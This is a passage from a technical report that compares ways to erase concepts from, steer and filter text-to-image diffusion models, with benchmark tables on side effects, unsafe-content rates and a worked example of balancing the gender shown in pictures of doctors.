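| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
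| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the concept less likely. Task Vector first trains it to make the concept more likely, then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods appear to remove the concept, but the second column shows that several mostly hide it. The methods that removed the concept most thoroughly also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, though the trade-off isn't strict. Applying ESD to the U-Net more generally, instead of only to cross-attention, halved the success of the search and reduced performance on unrelated concepts by less than one percentage point.

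The edited models also differed in what they drew in place of the erased concept. After gradient ascent or Task Vector, a prompt for that concept tended to produce the same substitute each time, while after ESD the pictures varied more. This fits the idea that the first two methods damage the concept itself and push the model toward a nearby one, whereas ESD stops the word from guiding the picture toward any particular subject.

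A concept can score low in one test and still be in the model. Task Vector did well in the table, but when Lu and colleagues covered part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* and asked the edited model to fill the gap, it still produced a recognisable version. In other cases, a concept stayed hidden during the search but came back in a different test. Memorised pictures also often survived the removal of the neurons that triggered them.

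High scores are also hard to interpret. The original model may fix much of a church's outline in its ten steps, and a network never trained on churches might be able to complete some of it. Lu and colleagues compared the edited models with the original, but not with a model trained without the concept, so it is unclear how much of the 62% for UCE comes from leftover knowledge. The search result is stronger evidence of such knowledge, since the edited model generated the whole picture.

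### What disappears along with the concept

Moon and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with concepts that a company might really want to remove. They chose ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten protected characters and three kinds of unsafe content, and used about 10,000 varied prompts for each. To measure side effects, they also asked for 100 things that CLIP places close to each erased concept. These are the results for the original model and four of the methods:

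| Model | Celebrities present | Styles present | Characters present | Unsafe content present | Related things drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.8% | 63.8% | 68.3% | 64.7% | 59.2% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 36.3% | 3.4% | 60.3% | 53.5% |
| ESD | 8.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 34.3% | 26.0% |
| MACE | 0.2% | 19.6% | 5.0% | 34.4% | 30.6% |
| Receler | 0.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 27.2% | 31.6% |

All four methods worked well on celebrities but badly on unsafe content, which is one of the categories operators most want to control. UCE barely reduced unsafe content. Moon and colleagues suspect that the methods did worse here because many different words can lead to unsafe pictures, whereas a celebrity has one name.

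Differences of a few percentage points in the table mean little for styles and characters, because the model used to judge those pictures was right only about 83% of the time. But the damage to related things is too large to be explained by such errors. After Receler erased the Pokémon character Pikachu, only 1 of 10 pictures for the prompt "a photo of banana" showed a banana, compared with 8 of 10 before. After UCE erased Pikachu, 6 of 10 still did. Bananas and Pikachu are both yellow, and another method produced bananas in the wrong colour. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that such damage can happen but not how often.

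Moon and colleagues also ranked the methods on each measure and averaged the ranks. UCE was sixth of seven at removing the concept but came first overall because it did so little damage elsewhere. An operator who relied on that average could choose a method that fails to prevent most unsafe pictures.

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, examined the boundaries of a concept more systematically. Erasing "car" should also remove red cars but leave buses intact. They combined each of 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, such as "small red wooden car".

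None of the six methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 fully erased a concept while leaving others intact. The erased objects and their variants still appeared in 23–35% of pictures, and things that should have stayed appeared in only 53–68%. Both figures were about 92% before erasure. The concepts closest to the erased one suffered most. In one example, all the methods removed birds, but the model still drew a red bird. Erasing "blue couch" also stopped the model from drawing blue chairs.

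Broad categories were even harder to erase. After the researchers erased "vehicle", 92–95% of the pictures generated from prompts for particular vehicles still showed one, almost the same as in the original model. The methods had changed the model's response to the word "vehicle", but had little effect on cars and bicycles. Erasing a general term such as "violence" may therefore leave the model able to produce most of the pictures the developer wanted to prevent.

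Erasure also sometimes moved a property to the wrong object. Given a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, an edited model left out the bench and drew a wooden bird. A property such as "wooden" spread to the other object in about 35% of the original model's pictures, and in 52–62% after erasure.

Erasing the variants of an object one after another worked better than erasing them all at once. But even for a couch, this required erasing 63 further combinations of size, colour and material. The developer also has to think of the variants first.

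All three tests used early versions of Stable Diffusion with U-Nets. UCE depends on each word having a fixed text vector, and many newer models don't have fixed vectors. Closed-form edits would need to be adapted to those models, and results from the older models may not predict how well the adapted edits work.

### Removing information and suppressing pictures

Even perfect erasure might not achieve what people want from it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers and policymakers often confuse the goal of removing the influence of particular training data from a model with the goal of suppressing certain outputs.

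The most reliable way to remove the influence of training data is to train a new model without it. But the new model may still draw what the developer wanted to prevent. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model whose training pictures all had Creative Commons licences. Its developers had not used unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the training data included personal photos that showed him, for instance some taken at Disney World. The model drew a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked for one.

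A developer could remove those photos too, but it is hard to know where to stop. To prevent pictures of Spider-Man, they might also have to remove photos of children in Halloween costumes, and perhaps pictures of other superheroes in red and blue. The model can still draw him if they remove too little, but removing too much makes it lose the ability to draw things nobody objected to.

Suppressing a model's outputs may leave the underlying information in the model. If a law requires a company to delete someone's photos from a model, stopping the model from drawing that person may not be enough. Bogen and colleagues count most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression, including those that change the weights, because they make an output less likely without guaranteeing that the information behind it is gone.

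An operator that wants to prevent certain pictures may therefore still need an output filter, even after changing the training data or the weights. The filter has to recognise Spider-Man, so the system retains information about him even if the image model does not. Changes to a model also cannot control how people later use a harmless-looking picture. Bogen and colleagues still see a role for unlearning, but they think courts and policymakers should judge it as a reasonable effort and not expect full compliance.

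Researchers who develop erasure methods accept much of this. David Bau, who helped develop ESD and UCE, co-wrote the critique. He and Gandikota also worked on the tests by Lu and colleagues, which found considerable traces of concepts that their own methods were meant to erase. But the tests also support a partial reply to the critique, because they found almost no trace of a concept after gradient ascent. Some methods may therefore do more than suppress outputs, though they badly damage the rest of the model.

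Lu and colleagues add that nobody has settled what an ideal method should do. If a developer erases Van Gogh's style, it is unclear whether Edvard Munch's related style should be erased too. Some of the results counted as failures may therefore come from an unclear goal, although this can't explain why erasing Pikachu also removes bananas.

Another argument for erasure, which Moon and colleagues make, is that people can get around filters. Lu and colleagues note that anyone with access to a model's parameters can also bypass methods that intervene only during generation, which is why researchers turned to changing the weights. This is a good reason to use erasure in open models, where it protects people who never try to undo it. But erasure is unlikely to stop someone willing to fine-tune the model, since Creţu and colleagues could add even a character the model had never learned.

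In a closed product, erasure and filtering can work together. Suppose an output filter catches 95% of unsafe pictures. With Moon and colleagues' prompts, 64.7% of the original model's pictures were unsafe, so about 3.2% of all its pictures would be unsafe and get past the filter. After erasure with Receler, about 1.4% would. The real improvement could be smaller, because the unsafe pictures the model still produces after erasure may be harder for the filter to recognise.

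## Steering generation from inside, and what affirmative control requires

Erasure and data filtering only remove things from a model, so an operator that wants women in half of its pictures of doctors has to steer the model toward that result. Steering methods differ in where they act and in how much their developers had to know about the network.

### Layout and sliders

Poses and room layouts are hard to describe in words, so *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced ControlNet, which lets Stable Diffusion take a second input alongside the prompt, such as a scribble, an outline, a depth map or the key points of a human pose. A user who wants the doctor seated on the left with one hand raised can supply that pose.

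The developers freeze the image model and attach a trainable copy of some of its blocks. *Text2Thermal* (2026), which builds on ControlNet, describes the connection between the two. In simplified form, a block computes

output = F(x) + Z₂(F_copy(x + Z₁(c)))

where F is the frozen block, x is its input and c is the encoded pose. Z₁ and Z₂ are small layers whose weights all start at zero. At the start of training Z₂ returns zero, so the output is F(x) and the model draws exactly as before. Training then gradually increases the influence of the pose. The loss is the same as for the image model itself.

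Developers don't need to know how the network represents a pose, because training finds the connection from examples. But they have to repeat the training for each kind of input. *Universal Few-Shot Spatial Control for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that depth maps, edges and outlines each need their own adapter, and aims to reduce the number of examples required. ControlNet also controls only what its input shows, so a pose determines where the doctor sits but not the doctor's gender.

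Sliders adjust a property by degrees. Many of them use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for which Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, give the formula

W_active = W + α · BA

W is one of the model's weight matrices, and B and A are two narrow matrices that training adjusts. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while B and A with a width of 4 contain 8,000 together. Concept Sliders, which the Activation Oracle competed against, add the product BA, scaled by α, to W. With an age slider, the user raises or lowers α to make a face older or younger.

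### Guidance away from a concept

Ordinary guidance pushes a picture towards the prompt. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a push away from a list of unwanted subjects, such as violence, nudity and blood. At each denoising step, the network makes three noise predictions: u with an empty prompt, p with the user's prompt and s with the list as its prompt. The program combines them:

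prediction = u + w × (p − u − m × (s − u))

The factor m decides, separately for every number in the latent, whether the extra push applies:

m = min(1, k × |p − s|) if p − s < λ, and otherwise 0

Here k and λ are settings that control the strength. (The paper prints a maximum instead of a minimum, but its text describes a cap at 1.)

In the example from the first section, u was 0.20, p was 0.30 and w was 5, so ordinary guidance gave 0.70. The medium settings are k = 1,000 and λ = 0.01. If s is 0.32, then p − s is −0.02, which is below λ, so m reaches its cap of 1 and the prediction becomes 0.20 + 5 × (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.10. If s is 0.25, then p − s is 0.05, so m is 0 and the prediction stays at 0.70. The rule is meant to find the places where the prompt already leads towards the list. It is crude because any s far above p also passes the test.

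In all but the strongest setting, the push starts only after 7 to 15 of about 50 steps, so the composition can form undisturbed. This fits the later finding that layout settles early. Another term strengthens the push wherever its direction stays the same.

Schramowski and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that real users had written. They generated ten pictures per prompt and ran two automatic classifiers on them. Only 1.5% of the prompts contained toxic language, yet the classifiers flagged 39% of the unsteered model's pictures. The last column shows the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of a reference set; lower is better.

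| Setting | Pictures flagged | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.76 |

Using the list as an ordinary negative prompt left 18% of pictures flagged. The 9% flagged at the maximum setting may be mostly false alarms, because the classifiers wrongly flagged harmless pictures at about that rate.

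FID got worse as the steering became stronger. In a user study, 62–64% of users judged the steered picture to be at least as good as the original, and the rest, over a third, preferred the original. The researchers read this as a slight preference for steering, but the 62–64% includes ties, so it doesn't show that.

For prompts that led to nudity, the medium setting tended to produce a bikini and the strong setting a dress. The user gets a picture instead of a black rectangle, but the operator specifies only what to avoid, and the network determines what replaces it.

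*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) retested Safe Latent Diffusion on three sets of prompts written to defeat safeguards against nudity. Stable Diffusion 1.4 failed in 80%, 81% and 96% of cases without protection, and in 48%, 63% and 88% with the method. The method also raised FID from 25.0 to 36.5 and lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, from 31.4 to 29.3.

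The paper attributes the problem to using a single list for four jobs: defining what to avoid, detecting it, supplying the correction and determining how long the correction lasts. One list cannot do all four well when harmful and harmless parts of a picture are mixed together. The new method makes these decisions separately at each step, and returns to the original safeguard when a further correction looks unreliable. Failures fell to 9%, 6% and 17%. FID improved to 32.7, which is still worse than without any safeguard, and the CLIP score dropped further, to 28.7.

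Safe Latent Diffusion works only if the network has learned what nudity and violence look like, since s comes from the network. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all such material from the training data. This conflicts with the approach in the last section, where developers tried to remove that knowledge. An operator that runs the model on its own computers can keep the knowledge and steer away from it, but if the weights are open, anyone can leave the extra term out of the calculation.

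### Suppressing features

A sparse autoencoder lets operators suppress a concept more selectively, because they can inspect the features before changing them. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained one autoencoder for styles and one for objects, each on activations from all 50 denoising steps. They used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that a benchmark's creators had fine-tuned to draw 20 kinds of object in 50 styles.

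To find the features for a concept such as "cartoon", they gave every feature a score at each step:

score = share of activation in cartoons − share of activation in other pictures

Suppose a feature has an average activation of 3 in cartoons, where the averages for all features add up to 30, and 0.2 in other pictures, where they add up to 40. Its score is 3/30 − 0.2/40 = 0.095. A feature for sharp edges might average 6 in cartoons and 8 in other pictures. It is more active than the first feature, but its score is 6/30 − 8/40 = 0, so the program does not change it. Most features scored close to zero.

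During generation, when a selected feature is more active than its overall average, the program multiplies that feature's activation by a negative number, so the feature pushes the image away from cartoons. The program doesn't change the other features or the part of the activations that the autoencoder cannot reconstruct.

Cywiński and Deja report the best results on the benchmark at the time. *SAEmnesia* (2025) objects that the autoencoder learned its features without labels, so one concept may be spread over several of them. The concept is then harder to remove because the operator has to find and suppress them all.

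### Training on finished pictures

Some developers steer models without examining their activations. In reward training, people or a program rate finished pictures, and the developers adjust the weights so that highly rated pictures become more likely. Developers can also train a model to answer a prohibited request with a safe picture, as OpenAI did for the thinking mode of Images 2.0.

The target can also be a property of many pictures together. In 2024 Xudong Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion using classifiers that estimated the gender and race of the people in its pictures, which moved the share of each group towards a distribution the developers had chosen. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares this model with a method that changes features, and its results are directly relevant to the doctor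 example.

### Two methods for diffusion transformers

The experiments so far used models with a U-Net. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered two diffusion transformers, FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Their method, SafeDIG, starts from pairs of prompts, one harmful and the other a safe version with as few changes as possible. It subtracts the harmful prompt's activations from the safe prompt's and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. During generation, it either moves the activations part of the way towards the autoencoder's safe version or pushes them away from features associated with harm.

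The researchers wanted a safeguard they could extend to a new kind of harm with few examples. They trained the autoencoder on six of I2P's seven categories. For the seventh, sexual content, they kept the encoder and retrained only the decoder.

They then generated ten pictures for each I2P prompt. On FLUX, the share of flagged pictures fell from 24.7% to 11.5% overall, and from 16.5% to 8.0% for the sexual category. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the overall share fell from 45.7% to 25.7%. They used the same kind of classifiers as Schramowski and colleagues, so some of the pictures still flagged may again have been harmless.

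A user who tries several times is still fairly likely to get a flagged picture. On FLUX with steering, 38.0% of prompts produced at least one flagged picture in ten attempts, compared with 54.0% without steering. If every picture had the same 11.5% risk, the figure with steering would be 1 − (1 − 0.115)¹⁰, or about 71%. The failures therefore cluster on certain prompts, where the method does much worse than average.

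Xue and colleagues also compared fixed places to intervene in FLUX, whose earlier blocks process text and image tokens with separate weights and whose later blocks use the same weights for both:

| Where the steering acts | Pictures flagged | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 24.7% | not given |
| Text encoder | 20.5% | 1.44 |
| Earlier blocks | 18.9% | 6.36 |
| Later blocks | 24.4% | 11.89 |

Late steering changed the pictures most but did almost nothing to reduce harmful content. The researchers suspect that by then the harmful content is too closely tied to visual detail. CLIP scores were between 26.6 and 27.4 at the three places, but without a score for the unsteered model, they don't show how much steering reduced prompt fidelity. The complete method reached its best safety result, 11.5%, by ranking the places and the two operations in advance, so these scores don't show how much quality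 it lost either.

Azam and colleagues steered attention instead. They used FLUX.1-dev with a LoRA adapter that someone had trained to make it draw nudity. This is a realistic problem for a website that runs the model itself but lets customers add their own adapters. The researchers first trained small classifiers to recognise attention patterns that accompany unsafe pictures. At each of 28 steps, their program records the attention, adjusts it and runs the network again with the adjusted version. The adjustment minimises

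loss = distance from safe attention + λ × unsafe attention + (1/η) × distance from the original attention

so it trades safety against faithfulness to the picture that the model was going to draw.

| Strength | Nudity on I2P (detector) | Unsafe on I2P (vision-language model) | Nudity with adversarial prompts | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 8.1% | 81.5% | 30.98 |
| Light | 53.3% | 7.0% | 80.0% | 31.00 |
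| Moderate | 45.5% | 4.0% | 78.0% | 30.99 |
| Strong | 39.6% | 1.7% | 70.5% | 31.01 |

Stronger steering reduced nudity and hardly changed prompt fidelity, but the two judges gave very different results. After strong steering, the detector still found nudity in 39.6% of cases, while the vision-language model classified 1.7% as unsafe. The detector counts exposed body parts and the vision-language model assesses the whole image, so an operator has to decide which is closer to its policy. With adversarial prompts, strong steering still left nudity in 70.5% of cases.

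Both teams found that older methods carried over poorly. In the test by Azam and colleagues, the closed-form edit UCE reduced nudity only from 56.3% to 53.8%, and ESD raised it to 59.4%. Xue and colleagues found that an adapted version of SAeUron reduced flagged pictures on FLUX from 24.7% to 21.0%, but increased the share of prompts with at least one flagged picture from 54.0% to 57.3%. In each case, the developers of a competing method adapted the older methods, and they had less reason to tune them well.

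### Six requirements for affirmative control

These methods mostly move pictures away from something. An operator would need more to reliably determine what a model makes and to know why the control works. The table lists six requirements, which are this report's own synthesis, with a test for each. The last column names the main sources.

| Requirement | Test | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| A stated target | People who have only the written target agree on whether a set of pictures meets it | Lu and colleagues; Azam and colleagues |
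| An internal quantity that tracks the target | A reading fixed in advance predicts the result for new prompts and random starts, and at different steps | Kowalczuk and colleagues; Yamamoto and colleagues |
| A causal handle on that quantity | Changing it changes the target by the expected amount, while changing random components does not | Tinaz and colleagues; Shi and colleagues |
| Little change to anything else | With the same random starts, other prompts give nearly the same pictures as before | Moon and colleagues; Saha and colleagues |
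| No other route to the same content | A search through other prompts, text vectors and unfinished pictures does not bring it back | Kowalczuk and colleagues; Lu and colleagues |
| Evidence that outsiders can check | People who don't work for the developer can repeat the other five tests | Ball and colleagues; François and colleagues |

### Varying a doctor's gender

The doctor is a good example because the target is harmless and easy to write down. Each picture should show a woman with probability one half, unless the prompt specifies the doctor's gender, in which case the picture should follow the prompt. An operator might prefer to match the share of women among real doctors, but it has to choose a target. With a target of one half, 500 pictures from prompts that leave the gender open should contain between 228 and 272 women about 95% of the time.

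Even this target leaves hard cases. The pronoun in "a doctor adjusting his glasses" specifies the doctor's gender, and the date in "a doctor in a British hospital in 1750" arguably does too. Google's Gemini failed on requests like the second.

Shi and colleagues come closest to meeting the target from inside. Their method, DiffLens, uses a sparse autoencoder with 5,120 features, trained on activations from the narrowest part of Stable Diffusion's U-Net. A small classifier reads the gender from the same activations at each step. To find the features that matter, the researchers calculated how much each one contributes to the classifier's answer:

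contribution = (s − s′) × average slope between s′ and s

Here s is the feature's activation, s′ is a baseline value, and the slope is how fast the classifier's probability of "male" rises with the feature. If a feature goes from 0 to 2 with an average slope of 0.1, it accounts for 20 percentage points of that probability. The researchers summed each feature's contributions over 1,000 generated pictures and selected the features with the highest totals.

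The classifier was accurate for gender and became more accurate towards the end of the process. The same features worked at every step, which is encouraging. But the four test prompts were all portraits, such as "a face of a doctor", and differed only in occupation, so they don't show that the features track gender in "a doctor at a desk", or when the doctor is a small figure at the back of a ward.

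To change the result, the program picks a gender at random for each batch of pictures and multiplies the features for that gender by 1.4 or 1.5. The choice is made by a random number outside the network, and the features carry it out. Shi and colleagues measured the imbalance that remained as the distance between the actual and the equal distribution, which for two genders is

imbalance = √2 × |share of men − 0.5|

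For Stable Diffusion it fell from 0.564 to 0.046, which means the more common gender's share fell from about 90% to about 53%. These are averages over doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, with 500 pictures each.

The measure averages a classifier's confidence rather than counting men and women, so a model that drew only androgynous faces, each rated 50% male, would score a perfect 0. The paper's sample pictures do show recognisable men and women, but a proper test of the target would count how many of each the model generates.

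Another experiment supports the claim that these features are a causal handle. It used P2, a model that generates faces without a prompt, and compared ways of choosing what to change:

| What the program changed in P2 | Imbalance | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.226 | 33.38 |
| The most active features | 0.303 | 32.70 |
| The neurons that contribute most | 0.072 | 41.68 |
| The features that contribute most | 0.002 | 31.93 |

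Changing the most active features made the imbalance worse, so a feature can be very active without controlling gender. Changing the right neurons worked fairly well but damaged the pictures, as we would expect if each neuron helps to represent several concepts.

The side effects in Stable Diffusion seem modest. FID improved slightly, and the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match the prompt, fell from 0.616 to 0.609. But gender is spread across several features. Some of the selected features represent short hair or a moustache, and another represents a head turned to the side, which is also associated with age in the model. An operator who turns up "male" may also get more stereotyped men. The researchers could separate gender from pose in examples, but they did not measure how often this works.

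Nobody has tested whether the old default returns through other connections in the model or with other prompts. DiffLens changes one place in the U-Net, and Tinaz and colleagues had to intervene very strongly at the same place because other connections bypass it. Unlike a prohibited picture, a picture of a man should still be available to a user who asks for one. The concern is that the doctors might be balanced by gender for "doctor" but still be nearly all men for "surgeon", for "Arzt" (German for "doctor") or for a doctor who wears a tie.

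Anyone who can send prompts to a product can easily check part of this result by generating 500 images of doctors and counting the women. Outsiders could also repeat the internal tests on Stable Diffusion, because its weights are public. For a closed product, only the company or an auditor it gives access to could run those tests.

The second half of the target is the least examined, since none of the four prompts stated a gender. If the program applied its random choice to "a male doctor", it would push half the batches against the prompt, so it needs a check that turns steering off when the prompt states a gender. A language model could do this, but the control would then again depend partly on an outside system that reads words. Such a system could also add "female" to half of the prompts, as OpenAI once did. Shi and colleagues did not compare DiffLens with this alternative, so it is unclear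 whether steering from inside works better.

### Does control need understanding?

An engineer could object that most of these requirements are unnecessary. Developers already change what models do by training them on finished pictures, without knowing which features represent a doctor's gender. Shi and colleagues' own comparison supports this objection:

| Stable Diffusion | Gender imbalance | Race imbalance | Age imbalance | FID (gender test) |
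|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.564 | 0.558 | 0.752 | 120 |
| Fine-tuned on finished pictures | 0.050 | 0.198 | 0.746 | 161 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.401 | 0.049 | 113 |

The fine-tuned model and DiffLens did about equally well on gender, and the fine-tuned model did much better on race. It did not help with age and had a worse FID, but in the gender test its pictures stayed slightly closer to the originals than DiffLens's did. Shi and colleagues used the developers' released model instead of training one for their own targets, so these results may understate what fine-tuning can do.

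ControlNet also supports the objection, since it controls poses precisely and nobody had to explain how the network represents them. In OpenAI's own test, its thinking mode produced less than a third as many prohibited pictures as its instant mode. An operator that cares about a known range of requests and can measure the results can often get the control it wants without explaining how the model works.

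The objection is weaker for requests that nobody has tested. If 3,000 test pictures contain no violation, the true rate for such prompts is probably below 0.1%, because a rate of 0.1% would give only about a 5% chance of seeing none. At 3 billion pictures a week, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 3 million violations a week. The bound also holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Several erasure methods looked almost perfect with ordinary prompts, but searching for other inputs brought the concept back in more than half of cases.

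Research on memorised pictures suggests that internal evidence would not necessarily have prevented this mistake, because an incomplete explanation can also give false confidence. Researchers had found neurons that triggered the copying, which gave them both an internal quantity to measure and a way to intervene, but other text vectors still produced the pictures. A test of the model's behaviour exposed the failure, although the researchers needed access to the model's insides to search for those vectors.

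The two kinds of evidence answer different questions:

| Question | Behavioural tests | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the control fail? | A rate for prompts like those tested | No rate without tests of behaviour |
| Does the model still have an ability it no longer shows? | Yes, if a search finds it. A failed search is weak evidence against it | Signs of it, if researchers know what to look for |
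| Which part of the network produces the result? | No answer | An answer for the components that researchers changed |
| Is an unfinished picture likely to break the rules? | No answer until there is something to see | A prediction partway through |

Some kinds of control are possible without understanding how a model works. Understanding matters most when an operator claims that a model cannot produce certain content, because no list of tested prompts can establish that. Internal evidence could support such a claim if it covered every way the model could produce the content, but no current method does. An explanation that predicts which untested prompts will break a control would be a good sign of progress, but so far researchers mostly explain failures after finding them.

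### What steering leaves to the operator

Neither kind of evidence supplies facts that are not in the system, such as whether a woman agreed to appear in a picture. The operator has to get that information from her, or from someone entitled to give it, before steering can act on it.

The methods also work regardless of the user's aims. Schramowski and colleagues warn that others could use their technique for censorship, or reverse the direction of the push to make a model that produces mainly inappropriate pictures. Azam and colleagues call their method "a policy enforcement mechanism rather than a safety definition" and add that tampering with it could cause unsafe pictures or excessive censorship. DiffLens can produce nearly any ratio of men to women, including almost only men.

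Users may not notice this steering. They can see from a refusal that a rule exists, but a steered picture looks like any other, and one picture of a male doctor isn't enough to work out what ratio of men to women the operator has set. Schramowski and colleagues therefore urge everyone who uses their method to state openly what it suppresses.
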